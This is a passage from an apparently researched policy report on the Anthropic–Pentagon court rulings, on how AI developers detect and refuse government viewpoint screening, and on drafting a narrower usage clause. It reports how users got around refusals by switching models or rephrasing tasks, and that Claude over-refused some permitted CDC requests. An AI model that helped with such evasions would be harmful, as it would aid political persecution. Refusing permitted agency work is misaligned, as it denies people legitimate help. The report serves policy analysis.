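1. It engaged in speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.
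2. The government's response was harsh enough to deter an ordinary person from continuing.
3. The speech was a substantial reason for the response.

The government can then raise the *Mt. Healthy* defence, which is that it would have done the same without the speech. In the Ninth Circuit, proving that it could have done so is not enough. The D.C. Circuit's test is worded a little differently and asks whether the speech "caused the materially adverse action". Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the government had done it real harm, so the two cases depended on the third element, causation.

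### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled without a trial that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied mainly on the officials' own words. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric and accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private negotiations had stayed polite. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's press statements among the reasons not to trust the company. The government had announced the punishment on social media before anyone had made the findings the law requires, and Lin saw no reason for this except to make an example of Anthropic.

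The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years, had praised Claude, and had never mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

Lin also relied on a court filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have saved the company. This is one of her weaker points, because Hegseth had offered on 24 February to let Anthropic avoid punishment by signing, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. Lin's explanation is that officials were negotiating in private while punishing the company in public, and would have quietly made a deal once they had made an example of it.

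The government wanted Lin to use the *Pickering* balance, which is more favorable to its side. She declined because the measures went well beyond ending a contract. Officials had barred Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to shun it, which an ordinary customer cannot do. She added that the government would lose under *Pickering* as well, because the measures were too broad for the risk it described.

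The government's account of that risk had also changed. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no rebuttal. Government lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive already poisoned. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that any software supplier could in theory deliver a poisoned version. The only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was that officials no longer trusted it.

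Lin found that the designation also broke the 2010 law, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. In her view that means covert acts, and a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company. Lin also ruled that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

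Anthropic also argued that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. Lin did not decide that claim because the retaliation claim was enough.

The ruling does not entitle Anthropic to any government business. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, though the administration was not united on it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

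### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 Act, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

The 2018 Act defines risk more broadly than the law Lin applied. It covers the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Katsas found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. He wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

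Lin had described what appear to be the same incidents very differently. In her account, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. She traced the military episode to a comment an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

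Katsas also rejected the due process claim. The 2018 Act normally requires notice before an exclusion but lets an agency delay it when national security is urgently at stake. He held that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then gave it a fair chance to object.

In a passage reprinted by Reason, Katsas agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy, but he found no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it a $200 million contract in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted only after Anthropic turned down the clause. Katsas thought insults such as "sanctimonious rhetoric" are seldom a good basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully. He also pointed out that Hegseth's post discussed the refusal,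 and he concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

Lin argued that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, so the limits alone could not explain the punishment. Katsas argued that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for just as long, so the advocacy could not explain it. The timing cannot separate the two causes, because Anthropic refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement on 26 February.

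The difference between the measures may explain more of the disagreement between the rulings. A customer that has lost patience with a supplier might well exclude it from its own systems, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed only that kind of exclusion. A refused contract term is a much less plausible reason for Hegseth to forbid thousands of private companies to deal with Anthropic at all. Both rulings could be right about the measures before them, although Lin also found retaliation behind the narrower Pentagon designation.

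Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion, so, according to Reason, she did not address the question of speech. If more of her colleagues agree with her, Anthropic could win without any ruling on whether the First Amendment protected it.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law | Exclusion under the 2018 Act |
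| Who can create a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main reason the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the clause |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

### Is refusing a contract term protected speech?

The D.C. Circuit's answer on causation makes it decisive whether Anthropic's refusal of the clause was itself protected speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because of that refusal. If the refusal was protected, this finding would prove the third element of Anthropic's claim instead of defeating it.

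Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the government had retaliated against its refusal to remove the limits, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government told Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" in a contract negotiation. Lin rejected that argument, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case on public-sector unions in which the Supreme Court treated bargaining with the government as speech on matters of great public concern. She held that Anthropic was speaking when it told the Pentagon and the public what its limits were and why it had them, but she did not hold that a refusal is speech in itself.

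Civil liberties groups with very different politics supported Anthropic. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), EFF joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the libertarian Cato Institute, the Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association in backing Anthropic's motion for judgment.

The best argument for protecting the refusal is that it expressed Anthropic's beliefs. Anthropic had published the limits, defended them as a matter of conscience, and said that giving them up would contradict its "deeply held values". Conduct can count as speech when it carries a message that onlookers are likely to understand, and few people who followed the dispute could have missed Anthropic's message. The Supreme Court also held, in the case about HIV funding, that the government may not make a group affirm a belief as a condition of receiving public money.

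But the all-lawful-uses clause did not require Anthropic to affirm anything. The company could have signed it and kept arguing in public for limits on surveillance. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold funds from universities whose law schools kept military recruiters away in protest at the ban on openly gay service members. The Court reasoned that the schools remained free to criticise the policy, and that if they had to explain why they were excluding recruiters, the exclusion was not expressive enough by itself to warrant First Amendment protection. A usage restriction in a contract needs the same kind of explanation, because a company might refuse surveillance work on principle, for fear of lawsuits, or because its model is bad at the job.

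Protecting refusals would also turn many ordinary commercial disagreements into constitutional cases. Any supplier that lost a bid over its terms could claim it had stood on principle, and agencies would have to defend their choice of software in court. A bare refusal therefore probably isn't protected, while the reasons a company gives for it are. The outcome then depends on whether officials acted because of the refusal or because of the stated reasons, and they can influence the answer by choosing their words carefully.

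### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

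The court had not announced a decision on the petition by late November. Full courts seldom rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In California, the Justice Department appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April against Lin's March order, according to the Associated Press' *Trump admin appeals ruling that blocked action in Anthropic dispute* (2026). It did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order, and the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, which Lin's August judgment has largely superseded. No appeal against the August judgment seems to have been reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's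 *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the California case as closed on 27 August.

For now, Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon as a contractor or subcontractor, but other agencies may not enforce Trump's order. Companies that sell to the military can still use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

### Consequences for a ban on viewpoint screening

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance might have stopped the Pentagon from screening millions of Americans' posts for their opinions. It would not have covered screening foreign students or a spreadsheet of grants. No court has considered a developer that refused to help an agency sort people or projects by viewpoint, so the two rulings apply to such a developer only by analogy.

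The safest inference is that an agency is free to stop buying from a developer that bans certain uses. Lin and the D.C. Circuit agree on this. If the agency said only that it wanted a product without those limits, the developer would find it hard to prove that a lost renewal was retaliation. Many agencies could find another model quickly, since several of Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use standard.

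How much further the government can go may depend on which agency wants the screening. Any agency head can use the 2018 Act, but only after finding in writing that the step is "necessary to protect national security". The National Endowment for the Humanities could hardly make that finding because a developer's chatbot won't look for DEI in grant summaries. The Department of Homeland Security would find it easier if a developer refused to score visa holders' posts, because officials have defended that programme as a search for supporters of terrorism. A developer's ban is therefore riskiest where screening can do people the most harm, including loss of their freedom.

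How a developer implements its ban may also matter. Katsas counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as evidence of risk, quoting the company's explanation that this training teaches the model to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom". A model that refused to sort people by their politics would closely fit that description. A ban that exists only in the contract leaves the model's behaviour predictable, although the majority also counted a dispute over contract terms against Anthropic. Precise wording might help by making it harder for officials to say they did not know what the model would do.

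The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, defends the broad reading of risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational danger even if it intends no sabotage. The argument has force for a weapons system in the middle of a battle but much less for a grant review, which can wait a week for a different chatbot. Yet it has no obvious limit, since every usage policy puts conditions on access. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a related complaint for the computer and communications industry, whose members sell to the government and have an interest in a narrow reading.

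Developers can't count on officials being as outspoken as Trump and Hegseth were. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from one in which the Ninth Circuit had ruled for the government earlier in 2026. In that case, officials had put hostile remarks about a union in talking points but kept them out of the order, which had a legitimate basis in national security. An administration that wrote a neutral memo about "unreliable refusals" and said nothing on social media would leave a developer with much less evidence of its motive.

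A developer that explains its ban in public gains some protection under Lin's reasoning, because the explanation is speech that officials are not allowed to punish. Michael's memo shows that officials might also treat the explanation as another reason to distrust the developer. A developer that keeps quiet avoids that risk but would have almost no basis for a retaliation claim. It could still argue that the agency had exceeded its powers under the supply chain laws, as Judge Henderson concluded in Anthropic's case.

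## Can a developer detect and stop viewpoint screening?

A developer has to detect viewpoint screening before it can fight an agency over it. It can read prompts and close accounts on its own service, but not once its model runs on a classified network. In either setting, an official who is refused or banned can often switch to another model the same day.

### What each deployment route allows

The clearest account of a developer's powers comes from facts the government did not dispute in Anthropic's lawsuit. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, so Claude may decline a request even when nobody is watching. Automated safeguards scan for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to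 the usage policy.

Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only some of this protection. Its monitoring tool records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot block a request or change an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Lin therefore called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sort Americans' posts by political opinion, Anthropic would probably have heard about it only from a whistleblower, a journalist or the Pentagon itself.

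Anthropic also could not have switched the model off or patched it like ordinary software. It would have had to train a new model to refuse more firmly, and the Pentagon could have chosen not to install it.

The table shows what a developer can usually do on each route. A contract can take some of these powers away.

| Deployment route | Can the developer spot a screen? | Can it block a request? | Can it cut off the agency? |
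|---|---|---|---|
| Its own service | Sometimes, from the prompts and the account | Yes | Yes |
| A cloud platform | Only if the platform shares what it sees | Mainly through refusals trained into the model | Usually only with the platform's help |
| An integrator's product | Sometimes, if the prompts pass through its own service | Yes, on the same condition | Only by cutting off the integrator |
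| A classified network | No | Only through trained refusals | No, but it can withhold the next version |
| Downloaded weights | No | Only through trained refusals, which a skilled user can remove | No |

An integrator may send prompts from dozens of agencies through a single account. The developer could then read every prompt and response in a viewpoint screen without knowing which agency was running it, or even that it was a government agency.

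### Why a screen looks like ordinary work

A researcher coding survey answers, a moderator checking a complaint and an official deciding whom to dismiss can all send a model the same prompt, so a single prompt may not reveal viewpoint screening. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns in what a user does over time. Dario Amodei raised a related concern about surveillance during the Pentagon dispute, arguing that AI can combine individually harmless public data, such as location records and browsing history, into a full portrait of a person's life, according to Fortune (2026). A monitor that checked each request separately could miss this kind of surveillance.

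A developer could still detect a viewpoint screen from several signs. The account may belong to an agency. The texts may include grant numbers, visa application numbers or people's names. The user may ask about only one side of an argument, whereas a survey researcher would normally count both. The strongest sign is what the user does with the labels, such as asking the model to rank the authors or draft letters cancelling their awards.

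Justin Fox would have left few of these signs. OpenAI could have seen a long run of grant descriptions, each with the same question about DEI. But Fox did the rest of the work in a spreadsheet and by email, so the step that turned labelling into viewpoint screening apparently happened outside ChatGPT. If he used a personal account, OpenAI may not have known that he worked for the government. A filter strict enough to catch him would probably also have caught ProPublica's reporters, who used a model to search science grants for "woke ideology" when they investigated a senator's list.

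Government screens are rare, which makes automatic detection even harder. Suppose that 100,000 accounts use a model to label political text, and that ten of them belong to officials screening for viewpoint. A detector that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would produce about 1,009 flags, of which nine would be correct. To find those nine, investigators would have to read the files of about a thousand scholars, journalists and campaigners. Many of those customers would reasonably object, because the developer would be examining political writing to judge the motives of the people who had uploaded it.

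A developer can learn about a use much more easily when the customer asks first. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies, including requests that involved surveillance of American citizens. Anthropic did not need any monitoring to stop those projects, because the contractors had described them. Contractors have a reason to ask, since they could lose a product they have already built. Fox had no such reason, because he needed a chatbot only for an afternoon or so.

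### The accounts that OpenAI has banned

OpenAI has published more than most companies about the accounts it closes. Between February 2024 and October 2025 it disrupted over 40 networks that had broken its policies, mostly by running scams, hacking or spreading propaganda. The cases closest to viewpoint screening involve users who apparently worked for the Chinese authorities or their contractors.

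OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts used to write sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool searched platforms such as X, Facebook and Reddit for discussion of Chinese politics, particularly calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The operators had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

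OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes similar later requests. One user wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content, purportedly for a government client. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, were travelling. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reports that the company banned accounts that had asked for a system to automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons".

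OpenAI says little about how it first noticed these users, but it lists the clues that helped identify them. They wrote in Chinese, and the Peer Review accounts were active during business hours in mainland China. Several users hid their location with a VPN, which routes a connection through another country. Some used the vocabulary of the Chinese police. The most helpful clues were the documents they gave ChatGPT while using it for office work. These included pitches, work reports and what looked like an end-of-year performance review, which revealed what the users were doing.

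OpenAI's decision was also easier than it would have been with an American agency. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so it could object to these users' access regardless of what they were working on. A federal official in Washington with a paid account is a legitimate customer, so OpenAI could object only if it decided that the work itself broke its rules.

The bans do not seem to have stopped any monitoring. The users mostly wanted help designing and promoting their tools, and OpenAI saw no sign that the tools ran on its models. The Peer Review code referred most often to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, in a version small enough to run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. OpenAI could not see whether, where or how anyone had used that code. Closing the accounts cut off the operators' help with copy-editing and programming, which they could replace.

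OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign that went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI connects with Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, after she criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. About two weeks after the refusal, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the report on X and other sites. The campaign reached almost nobody, partly because social media platforms removed, by the user's own count, nearly 200 of its accounts within days.

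OpenAI learned a great deal from the same account before banning it. In reports, the user described 300 operators in one province and more than a hundred tactics for silencing critics, such as filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended. The user also described experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, as part of a wider use of AI for monitoring and profiling. OpenAI could match only some of these claims to online activity, and the user may have exaggerated to impress superiors. Even so, a developer that can read the prompts may do more good by publishing what it learns than by closing the account.

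None of these reports describes action against an American agency. OpenAI may have found nothing to act on, or it might settle such a matter privately with the customer. Anthropic's announcements do not resolve the question either. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked attempts by "bad actors" to use its models for surveillance, among other things, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026). Anthropic is unlikely to use that term for a government agency with a contract.

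### What the models themselves refuse

In the Chinese cases, ChatGPT's behaviour depended heavily on how openly the user stated the purpose. It would not plan the smear campaign, and in the cases reported in June 2026 it refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. When users asked who funded a critical X account and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, it returned only public information, which did not include the answers. It gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data for the system to watch "key persons", but none on collecting it. But when the user connected with law enforcement asked it to edit status reports on the harassment of dissidents, it apparently did so.

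Labelling a paragraph is a neutral office task, like the editing described above, so a model has little reason to refuse. The accuracy studies are indirect evidence of this, since the best models could not have scored so well without answering most requests. But none of these studies involved a government that planned to punish people for what they had written. A more useful test would give a model the same texts with different stated purposes, including cancelling people's grants, and count the refusals.

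Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written down how they want their models to handle political repression. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, listed persecution and mass surveillance among the severe harms that models should never help commit. The October 2026 revision starts from faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A model that follows it would normally do what an official asked unless it detected that the request crossed one of those boundaries. The prompt "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" contains almost no sign of that.

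Anthropic makes a more direct argument in its constitution, the document that sets out the values it trains into Claude. In the January 2026 version, it points out that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary employees. Anthropic worries that AI could make those people unnecessary, and it wants Claude to refuse as some of them would have. The humanities endowment is a small example of the problem, because Fox got ChatGPT to supply objections that the staff had not raised.

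Even so, Claude might well answer Fox's question. The constitution's warnings about power concern extreme and illegitimate attempts to gain or keep it, and an official carrying out a president's published order can look entirely legitimate. Anthropic also makes some specialised models that the constitution does not fully cover. Fortune reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, attacked the constitution on X as a corporate plot to impose rules on Americans. The D.C. Circuit later counted Claude's trained restrictions as evidence of risk.

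Refusals can also affect agencies they weren't meant for. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Lin doesn't describe the prompts, but Claude may have refused them because a disease agency's questions about dangerous germs resemble those of someone trying to make a weapon. The fix may have taken a while, because an email from the Pentagon negotiations, sent that December or later, describes the issue as "now almost resolved".

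Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly, but the government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident to argue that the company could not be trusted. A developer that trained its model to refuse viewpoint screening should expect some mistakes of this kind. The model might refuse to code survey answers for a statistics office or sort complaints for a civil rights office, and each mistake would give officials another example to cite. The developer could fix these mistakes by loosening the model's restrictions for particular agencies, as Anthropic did for the CDC, but then an agency that screens viewpoints could ask for the same exception.

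### Moving to another model

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI, Google and xAI already held military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Workers at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Amodei and accusing the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by asking their employers to accept what Anthropic had refused. The companies themselves did not take a joint position.

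However, an official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Suppliers of sensitive systems also need security approvals, and a newcomer might wait as long as Anthropic did for its clearance.

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available after the health department turned off Claude. But an employee of the Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that there was "no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work, and that the decision would wipe out 18 months of effort, including a year spent training reviewers to write prompts. One of Anthropic's partners, however, switched to a competing model for its contract at the same agency, and Lin records no interruption in the work.

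These people were reviewing scientific studies and writing regulatory documents, which is much harder than answering "Yes" or "No". A plain-language question like Fox's works on any of the leading models without changes. Another supplier's model would label some items differently, but an official who never checked the first model's labels would be unlikely to notice.

If every commercial developer refused, an agency could still use an open-weight model. It would need someone to install the model and perhaps a security review, and it would have no supplier to call when something broke, but these are small obstacles for a department with its own technical staff. Even so, Chinese operators who already had open-weight models kept trying American ones. OpenAI found this ironic and could not explain it. Perhaps the commercial services were more convenient, or better at writing for an English-speaking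 audience.

The value of a refusal therefore depends largely on what the official is building. DOGE reviewed the humanities grants in about three weeks, and Fox could easily have switched to another chatbot. A system for the continuous vetting of visa holders has to collect posts from many platforms, match them to people and send the results to officers. If a developer withdrew from the project, the contractor might have to rebuild and retest the system, which could take months. The contractor would also have to explain the delay to contracting officers, engineers and lawyers, any of whom might object to the project or create records that a court could later order the agency to produce.

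## Should developers restrict it, or should the law?

A developer's ban covers only its own models, so an agency can often avoid it by changing supplier. A law could restrict the agency itself, whichever model it used, but the officials who would have to sign or enforce that law may be the ones who want to screen. Both sides of the debate have focused mostly on surveillance and weapons because Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over those uses. Many of their arguments also apply to viewpoint screening, though not always as strongly.

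### Arguments for a developer's ban

A developer can refuse the first prompt, before anyone gets hurt. McMahon's ruling, by contrast, came more than a year after DOGE cancelled the humanities grants, and the First Amendment hardly restricts labelling on its own.

Secrecy can keep a case out of court. In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander considers the claim that a contract for "all legal uses" already rules out illegal surveillance. He writes that a company could in theory wait for an illegal request and challenge it, but the request would probably be so heavily classified that the company could not mention it. Even in the humanities case, where nothing was classified, ChatGPT's role came out only through a court order.

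Alexander also makes an argument from conscience. In his view, companies owe the state only what the law requires, and the law includes freedom of contract and freedom of conscience. If the government finds a law that compels a company to help, he thinks the company should obey or accept the punishment for disobeying. He would rather see the Pentagon use the Defense Production Act than the supply chain label, because a government that forces unwilling scientists to build a surveillance programme should have to look authoritarian while doing it. This argument holds even if a rival would do the work anyway, since a person can decline to take part in something he cannot prevent. But it justifies only abstaining, which a company can do without monitoring its customers or trying to stop them.

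A model's refusal can also restore a human check. Without ChatGPT, Fox would have had to persuade the endowment's staff to find fault with grants they had cleared, or hire others to do it.

### Arguments against it, and the replies

The Pentagon's position is that elected governments, not suppliers, set the limits. In a January speech, Hegseth said the department would judge models by whether they worked "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). Emil Michael and the America First Policy Institute made similar objections to Anthropic's limits.

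The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the national security agencies to ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system their people depend on. As far as the law permits, the agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House blames President Biden's earlier rules for a dangerous dependence on single vendors.

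Some of the administration's critics share part of this objection. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the designation of Anthropic was legally dubious, but writes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that a company's terms of service "cannot and should not" set the legal boundaries of AI in war or surveillance, because that is Congress's job. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford University says contract terms are no substitute for proper governance, and notes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's ruled out mass surveillance of foreigners. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Hendrix that the dispute had shown the limits of relying on a company to enforce constitutional restrictions on the Pentagon.

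The argument for deferring to elected government is weaker for viewpoint screening than for weapons, because the First Amendment exists partly to stop elected majorities from punishing opinions they dislike. Fox was also not carrying out the wishes of Congress, according to McMahon's findings. The administration could reply that voters chose the president who issued the orders, and that a software company is no better placed than a judge to call them unlawful. This reply is strongest where the law supports the government. In American immigration law, for example, Congress has allowed officials to turn away foreigners who endorse terrorist activity.

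A company's own politics may also shape its rule. Trump called Anthropic "woke", and even Alexander, who supports the company, says that part of the reason it cares so much is that "some of them are libs". A developer with different politics could refuse to help the government find opponents of DEI but agree to help it find supporters. A rule can guard against this by naming no opinion and applying to whichever party holds office. But the developer still decides which breaches to pursue, and outsiders could check whether it was enforcing the rule fairly only if it published its refusals.

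Critics say a ban achieves little if another company will do the work right away. Alexander uses the same fact to defend Anthropic, arguing that the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI, so Anthropic was not stopping it from doing anything. Supporters of a ban therefore face a trade-off. A ban by one company leaves the elected government in charge but protects few people. A ban by every leading company would protect many more, but private firms would then be limiting the government without anyone having voted for it.

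Developer restrictions are also hard to enforce. In the Hendrix interview, Duffy asked how Anthropic would know that it was part of mass surveillance if, say, most of the country's commercial data brokers ran on its software. She argues in her article that if Anthropic did find out, it could do little except walk away. OpenAI has said it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, and that it doesn't expect this to happen. Duffy points out that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to leave.

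### A narrow clause and six uses

Critics are right that a careless ban would stop useful work. Suppose a developer adopted the simplest wording:

> Nobody may use this model to help a government classify people or their writing by political viewpoint.

| Use | Should a ban stop it? | Effect of the simple wording |
|---|---|---|
| Screening grants for a disfavoured theme | Yes | Officials can say that a theme is not a viewpoint |
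| Scoring visa holders' posts for hostility | Yes | Stops it |
| Summarising public comments on a proposed rule by position | No | Stops it |
| Detecting threats | No | Allows it, but officials can call an opinion a threat |
| Auditing an agency for viewpoint bias | No | Stops it |
| Academic labelling of political texts | No | Stops it if the work is for a government |

The clause's wording gives the right result only for the visa holders. The problem is clearest with public comments. US agencies usually have to invite comments before they adopt a rule, and a controversial proposal can attract hundreds of thousands. Grouping them by position helps officials see which objections they need to answer, and nobody is penalized for having commented. The ban should therefore apply only where a label helps decide something about the author, which would also allow most academic work. But an agency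 could then sort comments for a good reason and later give a list of opponents to the office that awards grants, so the clause also needs a rule against passing on labels with names attached.

The clause needs a different fix for the grant screen. Fox asked about a theme, and every funding programme has to exclude some themes. His question became a screen for opinions because he used it to reject work that was welcome under the endowment's own rules. A developer can write the clause to prohibit screening out a theme that is welcome under the programme's published rules.

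The clause can limit the exception for threats to statements that threaten or urge violence. Police could still search for people planning to attack a politician, but screening for the "hostile attitudes" that consular officers look for would remain banned.

To find out whether an agency punished one side, an auditor has to label the grants by viewpoint and compare the labels with the agency's decisions, so the clause should allow this. But an official could abuse the exception by claiming that the previous administration favoured one side and that he is cancelling grants to correct the bias. The exception should therefore let an audit be used to restore what someone lost, but not to take anything away.

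One more case falls outside the six. A health department may pay for an anti-smoking campaign, and it has no duty to hire groups that defend smoking. Without an exception for messages the government has openly adopted, the clause would get in its way. With these repairs it might read:

> Government bodies and people working for them may not use this model to sort people, organisations or their work by their actual or apparent opinions if the results will help officials decide whose speech to remove, or who gets or loses money, a job, a licence, an immigration status or their freedom. A theme counts as an opinion when officials use it to reject work that a programme's published rules allow. Officials who sort texts for another purpose may not pass the labels, with names attached, to anyone making such decisions. This rule does not prohibit finding statements that threaten or urge violence,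 checking an agency for viewpoint bias to restore what people lost, or choosing people to deliver a message that the government has publicly adopted as its own.

This clause would prohibit Fox's question and a score for visa holders' posts, and it would allow the four useful kinds of work. But it still has at least three problems.

The clause conflicts with the immigration law on endorsing terrorism, because it would treat a post that praises an attack without urging another as an opinion. A developer could add an exception for opinions that a statute expressly names, but a government that wants to censor opinions can pass such a statute. Keeping the clause as it stands means refusing some work that Congress has approved, a real drawback that the developer should acknowledge openly.

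An administration could also rewrite a programme's rules in advance to make a disfavoured theme ineligible. The clause would then allow screening by theme, though it would still forbid favouring one side of an argument on a permitted theme. The Constitution probably has much the same gap.

Compliance with the clause depends on how officials use the labels, which a developer usually can't see. The clause would work better as a written promise from the agency, with a named official certifying the purpose, than as a filter on prompts. A false certificate would at least be evidence in a later lawsuit.

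The nearest official equivalent is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to profile or monitor anyone "based solely on the exercise of rights" such as free expression. The word "solely" is a weak point, since an analyst could cite an expired visa along with a person's posts and say that the posts weren't the only reason. The clause above says "help officials decide" to avoid this.

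Schiff's bill also bars the Pentagon from inferring anyone's "political identity" for any purpose. This rule has the same fault as the simple wording, because it might stop a study of opinion among troops. Both of the bill's rules protect only individuals, so an official could still screen a list of research projects.

### Steps short of a ban

A developer could allow these uses with conditions. This would answer much of the objection about unelected companies, because officials would still make the decision.

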